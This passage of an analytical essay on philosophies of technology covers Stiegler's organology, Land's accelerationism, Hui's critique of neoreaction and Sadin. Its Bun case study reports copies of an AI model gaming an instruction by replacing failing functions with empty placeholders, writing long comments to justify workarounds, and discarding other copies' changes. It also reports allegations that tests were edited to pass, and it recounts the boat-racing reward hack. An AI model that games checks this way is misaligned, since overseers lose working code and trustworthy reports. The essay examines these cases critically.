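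In musicology, organology is the study of instruments, and Stiegler said he came to his broader version through that field while at IRCAM. The piano illustrates this broader version. In 1821 the piano maker Sébastien Érard patented a mechanism that let a player strike a note again before the key had fully risen. Composers such as Liszt wrote fast repeated notes to exploit it, pianists practised until their fingers could play them, and conservatories taught the technique.

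As a general rule, a change in one kind of organ forces changes in the other two but doesn't fix what they will be. Stiegler described the relation as a continual negotiation. Érard's mechanism, for example, made new music possible without determining what Liszt wrote.

### Why "What does the AI want?" looks badly posed

Organologists study the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions, since examining the piano alone could not explain Liszt's playing. They think that asking what the machine wants treats one part of this arrangement as the author of the result. Alombert takes this criticism from Simondon, who wrote in 1958 of a "mythical representation of the robot". In this representation, the machine is a human double with a separate existence, although humans design, make and use it. She would rather ask how automating writing will affect minds and societies, because writing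 systems carry people's messages and also shape how they think.

Alombert also thinks that "intelligence" is the wrong word for these machines, but the organological objection doesn't depend on that. Suppose a hospital and an insurer use the same language model. The hospital instructs it to find patients whose illness the doctors have missed, and the insurer instructs it to find claims to refuse. The question "What does the AI want?" then has two different answers because the institutions use the model for different purposes.

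The question is still meaningful. If the model flattered its users at both institutions, though neither had asked it to, the flattery would probably come from its training. Anyone predicting the model's behavior at a third institution would need to know about that tendency.

### Objective, policy and environment

Computer scientists usually describe an agent with three terms. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, the policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and the objective scores the results. If the agent receives a reward r at each step, a standard objective is to maximize the expected value of

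r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Picturing the program as an agent explains this well. If circling earns more points than racing, a program that keeps improving at earning points may well end up circling. This picture also suggests changing the scoring to fix the problem. Its other predictions include instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek some of the same means.

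The picture of AI as an agent works best when somebody can state the objective and list the possible actions, as in a game. It takes both as given, so it doesn't explain why the game's studio awarded points for hitting targets, or how the game affects people who spend their evenings playing it.

### How Sumner moved Bun to another language

A large software project from 2026 suits both approaches, because one engineer supervised dozens of copies of a language model and described what went wrong. The project involved Bun, a program that runs other programs written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year, before language models could help him. He used Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because programmers had released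 pieces of memory too early, twice or never. Another language, Rust, prevents many such mistakes by rejecting the faulty code before it can run.

Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He used about 50 automated workflows and a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had it write the result down as a guide. He then tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

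At first none of the new code worked. After the code was reorganized, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, until the new version passed all of them on six platforms. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

### Bun as a problem about agents

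An engineer who uses the agent picture starts with the specification. When Sumner instructed the workflow to make every part of the program compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Empty functions compile, so this met the instruction but defeated its purpose, much as circling the lagoon did. Claude also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

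The environment caused trouble too. Two minutes into the full run, one copy set aside unfinished changes in the shared files, another brought them back, and a command that discards changes followed. These commands are normal for a programmer working alone, but Sumner banned them and gave groups of copies separate working folders.

Despite the tests, the new version had 19 known faults that the old one did not, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a routine check also added a file to a list. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the file never reached the list there, although everything worked in the developers' version. If AI is pictured as an agent, faults should survive in places that its objective doesn't cover, as this one did.

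Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests could justify releasing so much code that no person had reviewed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how Sumner can trust the tests to catch mistakes in Rust if they let so many through in Zig. One answer is that Sumner also had other checks, since the reviewers could compare each new file with the old one and the Rust compiler checked most of the memory handling. But a comparison with the old code can't expose mistakes already in it, and Sumner reports that the port copied at least one.

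Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claim that some tests were adjusted so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the port skipped or deleted no tests, which doesn't rule out editing them.

Oversight was necessarily partial. The port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take a person 280 hours to read at one line a second, and 11 days contain only 264 hours. Sumner read a good deal of the code beside the original, but mostly he checked whether the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies. When he found a fault, he tried to correct the workflow that had produced it rather than the individual line.

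### Bun as an arrangement of people, machines and a company

An organologist would ask how Sumner knew that a long comment was suspicious. He had learned this by writing and repairing such code himself. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating Sumner's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model. These happen to match Stiegler's three kinds of organ. The engineer's knowledge is psychosomatic, the tests are technical, and the company that provided the money is social.

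The port preserved more of the engineers' existing knowledge than Stiegler might have feared, because Sumner kept the structure of the old program. He says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust. Newcomers, however, didn't get the year of practice through which Sumner acquired his knowledge, and they will have to acquire theirs another way. One established way is an apprenticeship with an experienced volunteer, but *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes generative AI as disrupting Google Summer of Code, a programme that introduces beginners to open-source projects.

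The change of language also changed who could maintain Bun. According to OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*, Sumner announced he was hiring people with more than five years' experience of Rust and of the older languages C or C++. More of the maintenance also became automated. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the developer Tero Piirainen reports that in August he counted 15,800 changes in one month from Bun's automated account and 790 from Sumner. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision, compared with 441 for React, another popular project.

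Piirainen was complaining that the new version still hadn't appeared. It came out within days, on 20 August, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fixed over 2,900 issues. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that a release on 10 October fixed 166 more. The project has clearly not collapsed. But a machine can repair faults faster than ever while fewer people understand the repairs, and Sumner doesn't report how well his team can work without Claude.

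The company's interests explain parts of this case that the code does not. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, which its programming tool, Claude Code, runs on. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, so his post also advertises his employer's model. In July Willison (2026) found the unreleased Rust version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code. Anthropic had therefore relied on the port in its own product before the stable release, which is better evidence of its confidence than a blog post.

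Disagreements between communities also mattered. OpenNET lists a dispute with Zig's makers over using AI to write code among the earlier reasons for leaving the language. Kelley, who was delighted to see Bun go, thinks the break came entirely from the two projects' different values, not the languages' features.

| | Agent picture | Organology |
|---|---|---|
| What it helps to explain | Why Claude wrote empty functions, why separate reviewers caught mistakes, and why faults survived where no test looked | Why Sumner could recognize a bad workaround, why Bun left Zig, and who benefits from the port |
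| What it misses | Where a supervisor's skill comes from, whether anyone will replace it, and why the company wanted the port | Which instruction will lead to which shortcut, and how to stop one program from undoing another's work |

Sumner used both ways of thinking. He explained the need for separate reviewers in the language of agents: "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted." His remedy was a rule that human programmers already follow, that authors shouldn't approve their own work. Under this rule, some copies of the same model defended a change and others attacked it. An engineer can describe them as two agents with different objectives, and an organologist can add that the objectives came from a custom of the profession. The two descriptions are compatible, and a person who has to notice that something is wrong needs both.

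### What Stiegler and Alombert want to build

Stiegler wanted automation to serve "disautomatization", the capacity to interrupt an automatism and do something it did not prescribe. Sumner exercised this capacity when he stopped a workflow and rewrote its rules. In the abstract of his lecture *Work as Dis-Automatization*, Stiegler distinguishes work from employment and links work to the power and knowledge to disautomatize. An employee who approves whatever the software suggests is not working in this sense.

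For Alombert, Wikipedia is the best existing example. Its contributors argue about an article under rules everyone can read, and anyone can reopen the argument later, whereas ChatGPT's users can't see or change how it produces its answers. Wikipedia is also highly automated. Since 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has removed obvious vandalism within seconds, which leaves editors more time for disputes that need judgement. Editors can restore anything it removes by mistake.

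Stiegler also wanted tools for annotation and interpretation. His institute at the Centre Pompidou developed *Lignes de temps*, software that lets viewers divide a film into segments and comment on them. Two viewers can then compare where they think a scene begins and argue about it.

Tournesol applies the same principle to recommendation. Its users judge videos by published criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the subject. Alombert wants the public to have a similar say in what AI systems are for and how they make money. This is harder for a large model than for an encyclopedia, because a volunteer who can correct a sentence can't predict what changing one of a model's billions of parameters will do.

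The most ambitious proposal concerns how value is measured in an economy. Stiegler argued in Durham that societies have distributed productivity gains mainly through wages, and that this must fail once machines do most of the production. He wanted payment to depend on people's capacity for disautomatization and, like Hui, drew on the work of Amartya Sen. His "contributory income" borrowed from the French scheme that supports performing artists between engagements if they work 507 hours in a year. They can use the free time to rehearse.

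The Bun port was a bargain by ordinary accounting, since it cost $165,000 for work that Sumner estimated at three years of skilled labour. Under Stiegler's criterion, Anthropic would also have to record whether anyone had become a better programmer. That would be worth knowing, but Stiegler never settled how to measure it, and a company that had to pay for it would want a number.

People have tried collective editing, annotation software and collaborative recommendation, but the new way of counting value has not gone much beyond Stiegler's local project in Plaine Commune.

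The existing projects also depend on arrangements they don't control. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia's pages had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, and it partly blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions without sending readers to the site. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so a chatbot trained on the encyclopedia could weaken the group that writes it, even though nobody gave the chatbot that objective.

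### Predictions or only questions

The rule that a change in one organ forces changes in the others is too vague to test. It holds whether Bun's engineers lose their skills or learn Rust and become better programmers. A prediction would have to specify which skill will change, in which direction and under what arrangement.

One such prediction is that the same machine will affect people differently under different rules of use. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found such a difference in a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, published in 2025. One group practised mathematics with a program that resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used a version of the same model that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. During practice, the first group scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and the second scored 127 per cent higher. In an exam without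 the program, the first group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it, while the second did about as well as those pupils.

Studies of programmers support the same conclusion. In an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in January 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

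Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if one used AI to practise better and the other used it to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of the contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, and the results are consistent with the idea that qualifying contests that ban AI can reveal this difference. Yao had to infer who used AI from signs such as fewer failed attempts, which could also reflect improved skill. Still, the study connects a skill, a tool and an institution, as an organologist would want, and gives quantitative results.

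Most of these results could have been predicted just from knowing that people lose skills they don't practise. Organology directs attention to the right variables, but it doesn't supply the predictions. Its followers also tend to interpret cases rather than test hypotheses. For example, *Dis-automation* (Crogan, 2023) uses it to interpret the work of artists and other creative makers, some of whom Crogan interviewed for a research programme on automation.

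Defenders of general organology can reply that it aims to prescribe rather than predict, since Ars Industrialis expects the study of a technique to end in prescriptions. If people follow a good prescription, they prevent the harm, and a forecast of that harm turns out wrong, as a forecast of flooding does when a city repairs its flood defences. Stiegler also thought people were capable of bifurcations, so he would have distrusted an organology that claimed to predict what they will do.

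Defenders of general organology could add that the agent picture doesn't predict anything by itself either. Any behaviour maximizes some objective, if only that of behaving in exactly that way, so the picture yields predictions only when someone specifies the objective beforehand. This is correct, but engineers specify objectives every day and quickly find out when they have chosen badly. A doctor prescribing a treatment likewise needs some idea of what will happen with and without it.

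Organologists could make an equally specific prediction about Bun. Without Claude, engineers who joined after May 2026 will be slower to repair faults than engineers who worked on the old code and have been programming for just as long. Sumner could test this by turning Claude off for a week and giving both groups the same list of bugs.

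## Critiques of accelerationist and neoreactionary visions of machine intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks people are running out of time to make decisions such as turning Claude off for a week. He is the best-known accelerationist. Accelerationists want to speed up the technical and economic changes that capitalism sets off. Land also belongs to neoreaction, an anti-egalitarian and anti-democratic current whose other main writer is the American programmer Curtis Yarvin. Yuk Hui and several French authors have criticized these currents. Land took much of his vocabulary from Gilles Deleuze, so the dispute is partly about the legacy of French philosophy.

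### Capital as a runaway process

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts from cybernetics. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature, while positive feedback amplifies it. Land thinks capitalism is a positive feedback circuit, because commerce pays for industry and industry produces more to sell. As the circuit tightens, it depends less on anything outside it, including people, so he treats the growth of capital and automation as one process. He grants that this process has no meaning beyond its own growth, and calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master". In the 1990s he had described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources.

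Land sees no point in criticizing this process or planning a revolution against it, since capital already destroys its own forms faster than any revolutionary could. He also doubts that institutions can steer it. Deliberation takes time, and the process keeps shortening the time available, so he suspects that any public debate about acceleration begins too late.

Such a loop keeps growing only if each round returns more than was spent on it. If every euro spent on machines earns enough to buy 1.10 euros' worth of new ones, the stock grows more than tenfold in 25 rounds, but at 90 cents' worth it shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size. Land gives no reason why the return must stay above one euro when energy, chips or customers run short.

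### Deleuze's heirs, left and right

Land's central term, "deterritorialization", comes from Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They used it for release from a fixed arrangement, as when a peasant leaves his village and sells his labour in a city. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) they ask whether the revolutionary path is for a country to withdraw from the world market or to go further in the market's direction and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche. Land chose the second path, though e-flux notes that Deleuze and Guattari ultimately advised caution.

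Hui and Morelle (2017), in *A Politics of Intensity*, compare this programme with that of Gilbert Simondon, from whom Deleuze took part of his account of change. Simondon's model of change is a solution holding more dissolved salt than it normally could. Once a crystal starts to form, it releases heat that speeds up the formation of others, until the solution reaches a new, more stable structure. Hui and Morelle distinguish this acceleration, which ends once the change is complete, from one that only prolongs itself and pushes people further from the centre of production. Simondon called automation the lowest level of technical perfection and preferred machines that people work among, as a conductor works with musicians.

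The comparison shows that Land gives no account of what a successful acceleration would lead to. But Simondon's crystals don't show that technological change will settle down in the same way, and Hui and Morelle call his use of the analogy questionable.

In a 2013 manifesto, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to give acceleration a socialist purpose. *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2014) defines their position as the view that a left-wing project should begin from capitalism as it is now organized and release what is latent in it. For example, a public health service could adopt the software that a supermarket chain uses to predict demand. Land replies that their position requires an artificial separation between capitalism and technological acceleration, because whatever consistently feeds acceleration is essentially capital.

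This reply makes Land's thesis true by definition. The US Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet, and Soviet ministries put the first satellite into orbit. Land's thesis is false unless he counts both as capital, and if he does, it gives no reason to prefer markets to governments.

### Yarvin and the effective accelerationists

Yarvin began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. He argues that voters in a democracy don't really govern, because universities and the press decide which opinions are respectable and nobody can vote them out. He calls these institutions "the Cathedral". He would replace democracy with a state run like a company, under a chief executive who answers to its owners. According to boundary 2, he has presented his software project Urbit and his blog as parts of one mission, to democratize the internet's monopolies and "dedemocratise" politics.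 An obvious objection is that residents who own no shares couldn't dismiss a bad chief executive and could only leave. His case against democracy doesn't depend on machine intelligence, so refuting it wouldn't refute any forecast about AI.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders claimed that physics favours arrangements that capture and use more energy, that intelligent civilizations do this especially well, and that people should therefore build AI quickly. They professed no particular loyalty to biological life. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a related case for speed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023, which lists Land among its heroes.

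Some accelerationists argue from thermodynamics that people should speed up the use of energy. Stiegler also began from thermodynamics, but he asked people to hold entropy back. Physics supports neither recommendation, because describing what a process does to energy doesn't establish whether people should encourage it. A forest fire, for example, uses up energy very effectively, but that is no reason to start one.

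### Hui on the unhappy consciousness

*On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (Hui, 2017) begins with Peter Thiel, an investor who has backed Yarvin's company. In a paper for a 2004 conference, Thiel argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that the Enlightenment's heritage had failed. He asked how the West could fortify itself without destroying itself. In 2009 he said that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

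Hui sees this as what Hegel called the "unhappy consciousness". Someone in this state feels a contradiction within herself but cannot understand it, so she places what matters most outside herself, as a believer may find all goodness in a distant God. The neoreactionaries see the Enlightenment as both their own tradition and a hostile power. Hui calls it their *pharmakon* because they credit it with the West's commercial and creative energy and blame it for the West's weakness.

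He then shows that neoreactionaries misjudge the Enlightenment they reject, which was never uniformly democratic. Diderot and Thomas Paine attacked monarchy, while Hume and Burke defended an aristocratic order, so neoreaction revives one side of an old Enlightenment quarrel. Yarvin's use of history is also confused. He calls himself a Jacobite, a supporter of the divine right of kings, but models his ideal state on that of Frederick the Great, who rejected divine right and sheltered Voltaire.

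Hui's main claim is that neoreaction appeals to people now because it expresses Western anxiety about losing a privilege. For centuries, technically stronger countries exported their knowledge and values to weaker ones, often by force, as Britain did to China in the Opium Wars. Westerners called this universal progress while they benefited from it, but now China competes with them. The neoreactionaries blame equality and political correctness for a decline that Hui attributes to globalization itself.

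Hui's evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the number of bars in Barcelona that Chinese families run. His diagnosis fits Thiel, who explicitly asks how to save the West, but it fits Land badly. Land lives in Shanghai and admires it, Hong Kong and Singapore for putting productivity before politics. Hui concedes that Land doesn't ask how the West could keep its supremacy and merely uses the neoreactionaries to advance his own agenda.

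Hui has a better argument against Land. Land accuses progressives of treating a local Protestant tradition as universal reason, yet he expects an intelligent machine to absorb every culture, which Hui calls another kind of universalism. In Hui's view, neoreactionaries therefore keep the single technological future they should have questioned, and change only who governs on the way there. They also turn the singularity into a prize that states compete for, which brings war closer. Hui doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he rejects the idea that technology fixes our future in advance.

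### Many technological paths

Hui wants philosophers to "fragment the world according to difference", in technology as well as customs. *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui, 2017) describes globalization as raising one region's worldview to a supposedly global standard. "Cosmotechnics" is his term for the way a culture's technical activities bring together its moral order and its picture of the cosmos. If there are several such orders, technology could develop in several directions, and there is no reason why all of them should end in the singularity.

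France once had, in a modest sense, a technology of its own. In 1982 the state telephone service launched Minitel, a network of small terminals that people used to look up numbers, book trains and exchange messages. Users paid through their telephone bills, so the services didn't need advertising. Minitel shows that a country can build an online network on different principles, but it closed in 2012, after most of its users had moved to the web.

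The hardest objection to Hui is that competition might defeat a different technological path, just as Vernor Vinge argued it would defeat any attempt to hold back superhuman machines. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025), Hui admits that East and West are now developing the same technology with the same aim of domination. He thinks East Asia has acquired an unhappy consciousness of its own, because it can surpass the West only by accelerating faster, at the expense of its traditions. He also asks how anyone can be sure that pluralism isn't "just a disguised monism".

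That fairly describes a world in which an American chatbot and a Chinese chatbot work the same way. Hui responds by calling for biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity, as he does in his essay on ChatGPT. He says what he wants but doesn't explain how a country that chose a slower path would protect itself from one that didn't. A treaty might protect it, and so might techniques that are better at something people value.

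### The technofascism debate

Hui's 2025 essay responded to the election that made J. D. Vance vice-president. In France, the journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet published *Apocalypse Nerds* the same year, and Jean-Louis Missika and Henri Verdier interviewed them about it in *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026). The two journalists define technofascism as the combination of an authoritarian libertarianism with a fascistic exercise of power. These libertarians want free markets and a strict social hierarchy. Hadjadji and Tesquet see fascism as a process that didn't end with the regimes of the twentieth century and can restart in new forms.

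Several of the links they describe are documented. Thiel gave about $15 million to a group supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance had earlier worked for one of Thiel's investment firms. In a 2021 interview, Vance mentioned Yarvin while arguing for mass dismissals of civil servants. In April 2025 the American immigration agency ICE awarded Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded, a contract of about $30 million for software to help with deportations. These facts establish influence and business interests, but not that the government is carrying out Yarvin's programme. Rumours are even weaker evidence. In early 2017 people said that Yarvin was in contact with Trump's adviser Steve Bannon, but boundary 2 reports that nothing came of it.

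Other links in the interview rest on resemblance. Historians have identified a promise of national rebirth through purification as central to fascism, and Hadjadji and Tesquet find the same promise of regeneration in some transhumanist writing. Hospitals also promise regeneration, so this resemblance alone doesn't establish a link with fascism. Herbrechter (2025), in *Vers la deconstruction du transhumanisme*, similarly groups neoliberalism, populism and transhumanism into a "trinity" that Europe must either accept or resist by becoming a fortress. This may describe the politics around Trump, but it doesn't fit the Association française transhumaniste, which relies on public health systems.

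The participants also disagree about how much the ideas matter. Hadjadji thinks ideology mostly hides a search for profit, and Tesquet recommends reading Thiel's investments as his manifesto. Missika objects that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that other executives joined Trump out of pragmatism. He predicts that the pragmatists will adapt again if the Democrats win the midterm elections. If he is right, the term "technofascism" describes a few investors better than the whole industry.

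Critics disagree about the term "technofascism". Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, defends the comparison with fascism by pointing to similar mechanisms of control, forms of organization and ideological patterns. The artist Grégory Chatonsky argues in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme / From Technofascism to Vectofascism* that the term is almost journalistic and names only what everyone can already see. Holcblat (2026), in *Modern counter-revolution and fascism*, cites a long list of rival names, including state capitalism. The choice of name matters to historians and campaigners, but it does not establish what a more capable machine would do.

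### The same forecast with opposite conclusions

Land and the people who fear misaligned superintelligence both think machine intelligence may escape human control. Critics who treat them as one movement overlook how differently they respond to that possibility.

| | Could machine intelligence escape human control? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, and people never controlled the process that produces it. | Stop trying to restrain it. |
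| Effective accelerationists | Perhaps, but they expect good results. | Build it faster. |
| Srnicek and Williams | They think people can take control of technology from capital. | Redirect it to socialist ends. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, and it would kill everyone. | Stop its development by treaty. |
| Hui | He leaves the possibility open. | Refuse the race and develop other technologies. |

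Most objections to Land therefore don't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Hui objects that the neoreactionaries want superintelligence to save people from politics, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to negotiate and enforce an agreement, which is politics on a very large scale. A writer can also describe capital as a machine that uses people without being a neoreactionary. The French philosopher Jean Vioulac, who draws on Marx and Heidegger, describes it similarly in *La Logique totalitaire* (2013) and condemns it.

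Land rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis because, he argues, a machine devoted to becoming more intelligent would outcompete one devoted to anything else, such as making paperclips, so increasing intelligence would become the only lasting goal. In effect, he accepts that machines with different goals would seek the same means, then treats one of those means as the end. If he is right, a machine that engineers had successfully given humane goals would still lose to a rival without them, which Yudkowsky could take as a further reason for a treaty.

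Two objections do carry over. Showing that self-amplifying growth must soon run into physical limits would weaken both Land's forecast and the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion, though not the fear of a machine that people improve slowly. If Land is right that competition makes collective restraint impossible, the treaty will fail.

Hui blurs the two groups in a footnote to the 2017 essay, where he recommends a book on neoreaction and counts Yudkowsky among the movement's main thinkers. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute for years, but Yudkowsky has publicly rejected neoreaction, and the two men now want opposite things. Thiel once compared strong AI to a cosmic lottery ticket that could bring either utopia or extinction. In 2025 he gave private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, whom he imagined as someone who would use the fear of catastrophe to stop science. Newspapers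 that obtained recordings reported that he named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

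## Éric Sadin on AI as a power that states the truth and dictates action

Éric Sadin thinks that those who use the word "technofascism" blame too few people. In an interview with Libération (2025), he says that fascism imposed a single order by authority, whereas AI spreads through a coalition of four groups: technology companies that sell it, politicians who see it as capitalism's bright future, firms and public bodies that use it to cut costs, and billions of individuals who find it convenient or entertaining. In *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle* (2018), his best-known account of what these groups are bringing about, he argues that people once used computers to handle information, then began to let them establish what is true, and now increasingly take orders from them.

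### From storing information to giving orders

Sadin calls AI's power to establish what is true "alethic", from *alētheia*, the Greek word for truth as unveiling. Sutherland (2025), in *Technocritique and its limits*, uses the phrase "algorithmic alētheia". For example, a bank clerk in 1980 could look up whether a customer had missed a payment. A clerk today can see an estimate of how likely the customer is to miss one in future, which no record could have shown. Sutherland sees some influence of Heidegger in the term, but thinks Sadin owes more to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. In *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), whose title Sadin adapts, Ellul described a logic of efficiency that keeps spreading into every part of life.

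The next step leads from truth to action. In an interview with Carmona (2020), Sadin says that an exact result only claims to reproduce an objective state, while a truth calls on people to adjust their behaviour to it. A newspaper article by Sadin (2018) distinguishes three degrees of pressure:

- **Suggestion:** a digital assistant recommends a diet.
- **Prescription:** a system determines whether a bank grants a loan.
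- **Coercion:** a system dictates a worker's movements, as when a voice in a headset sends a warehouse picker from shelf to shelf.

Sadin's distinction between exactness and truth is odd, because many truths require nothing of anyone. Most people, for example, don't need to act on the fact that the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. He describes something closer to a verdict, a finding that somebody is expected to act on. The degrees also differ mainly in the penalty for disobeying. Ignoring the diet carries no penalty, but an employer may fire a picker who ignores the headset.

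Sadin sometimes accepts the claims of the companies he attacks. In *La inteligencia artificial* (2019), an extract from his 2016 book *La Silicolonisation du monde*, he reports that some insurers already thought IBM's medical system Watson more competent than doctors. But Watson's advice on cancer disappointed many hospitals, and IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022. Sutherland complains that Sadin takes the industry's hyperbole at face value. The philosopher Roger-Pol Droit recommends the 2018 book in his review, *Ainsi naquit la vérité artificielle*, but concedes that one could accuse Sadin of seeing only the dark side.

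### Generative AI and the counter-summit

Sadin's 2018 book also predicted that chatbots would become almost the only interface between people and reality. Sutherland considers this increasingly plausible. After ChatGPT appeared, Sadin published *La Vie spectrale* (2023) and *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), the second of which appeared in Spanish as *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026). In these books he worries less about machines that judge and more about machines that write, draw and compose in people's place.

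The 2025 book opens with a fable about nightingales, which learn to sing by listening to their elders and try to outdo one another. One morning some of them announce an invention that will produce the songs on request. Nearly all the others give up practising, and Sadin's point is that nobody forces them to.

Sadin calls the output of language models "thanatologos", a language of death, because he thinks they can only repeat what people have already said. He also warns of a "linguistic capitalism" in which chatbots learn how a person talks and choose the words most likely to make her buy something. A chatbot that someone consults about her health, marriage and shopping can influence her through its suggestions many times a day, and its owner decides what it promotes.

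In February 2025 the French government held an international AI summit at the Grand Palais in Paris. Sadin conceived a counter-summit at the nearby Théâtre de la Concorde on 10 February, and the French journalists' union SNJ co-organized it, according to Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025). In a Green Left article published beforehand, Sadin promised testimony from teachers, journalists, literary translators and makers of animated films. The translators would describe publishers who paid them less to correct a machine translation than to translate the book themselves. Sadin wanted each profession to draw up a charter of minimum demands without waiting for legislators.

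Sadin also criticized artists who were asking AI companies for royalties, because by asking for payment they accept that machines may take over creative work. His position is consistent, but a translator who needs the income might reasonably want both the royalty and the ban. He told Libération that the event drew a crowd but the momentum then faded. He therefore ended the 2025 book with seven demands and seven kinds of action, and gave people two or three years to use them.

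### Rouvroy and Berns on steering without stating anything

In a 2013 article, the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns, who both work in Belgium, described "algorithmic governmentality", adapting Michel Foucault's word for the ways people's conduct is steered. They divide it into three stages. Organizations first collect huge amounts of data, often before they know what they want it for. Software then looks for correlations. Finally, the organizations use the correlations to anticipate what individuals might do, and change their surroundings accordingly.

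An online shop might offer a customer a discount when customers with similar records tend to leave. She learns nothing about herself and doesn't have to believe anything. Rouvroy and Berns argue that this kind of government bypasses people's capacity to reflect and give reasons. It works on fragments of data that mean little by themselves, and on profiles that describe no one in particular.

Sadin's alethic power depends on somebody accepting the result as true, whereas the power that Rouvroy and Berns describe may work best if nobody notices it. A person who wants to resist a verdict can demand the reasons for it, but the shop's customer must first discover that the price she saw depended on a forecast of her behaviour.

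### A credit score before the Court of Justice

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender alone had made the decision.

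European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them significantly. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's reading of the law, the woman could have been left without an explanation. The agency would have owed her none because it only calculated the score, and the lender couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

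The ruling gives Sadin legal support for his prescriptive degree, because the judges accepted that a number can in practice settle what happens to somebody. But the number contains no instruction. Suppose that a lender earns 5 euros on a 100-euro loan if the customer repays and loses 60 if she defaults. If she has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, the lender can expect

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5 euros

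and will refuse. A lender whose higher rates earn it 15 euros can expect

0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 60 = 7.5 euros

and will accept. The same estimate leads to opposite decisions because the lenders charge different prices. Sadin could answer that this freedom is mostly theoretical. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans.

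The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim. SCHUFA announced in 2025 that it would introduce a simpler score with twelve published criteria. These changes count against Sadin's claims to Carmona that liberal democracies write their laws to support the data economy and that faith in regulation is naive.

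### A risk score for French families

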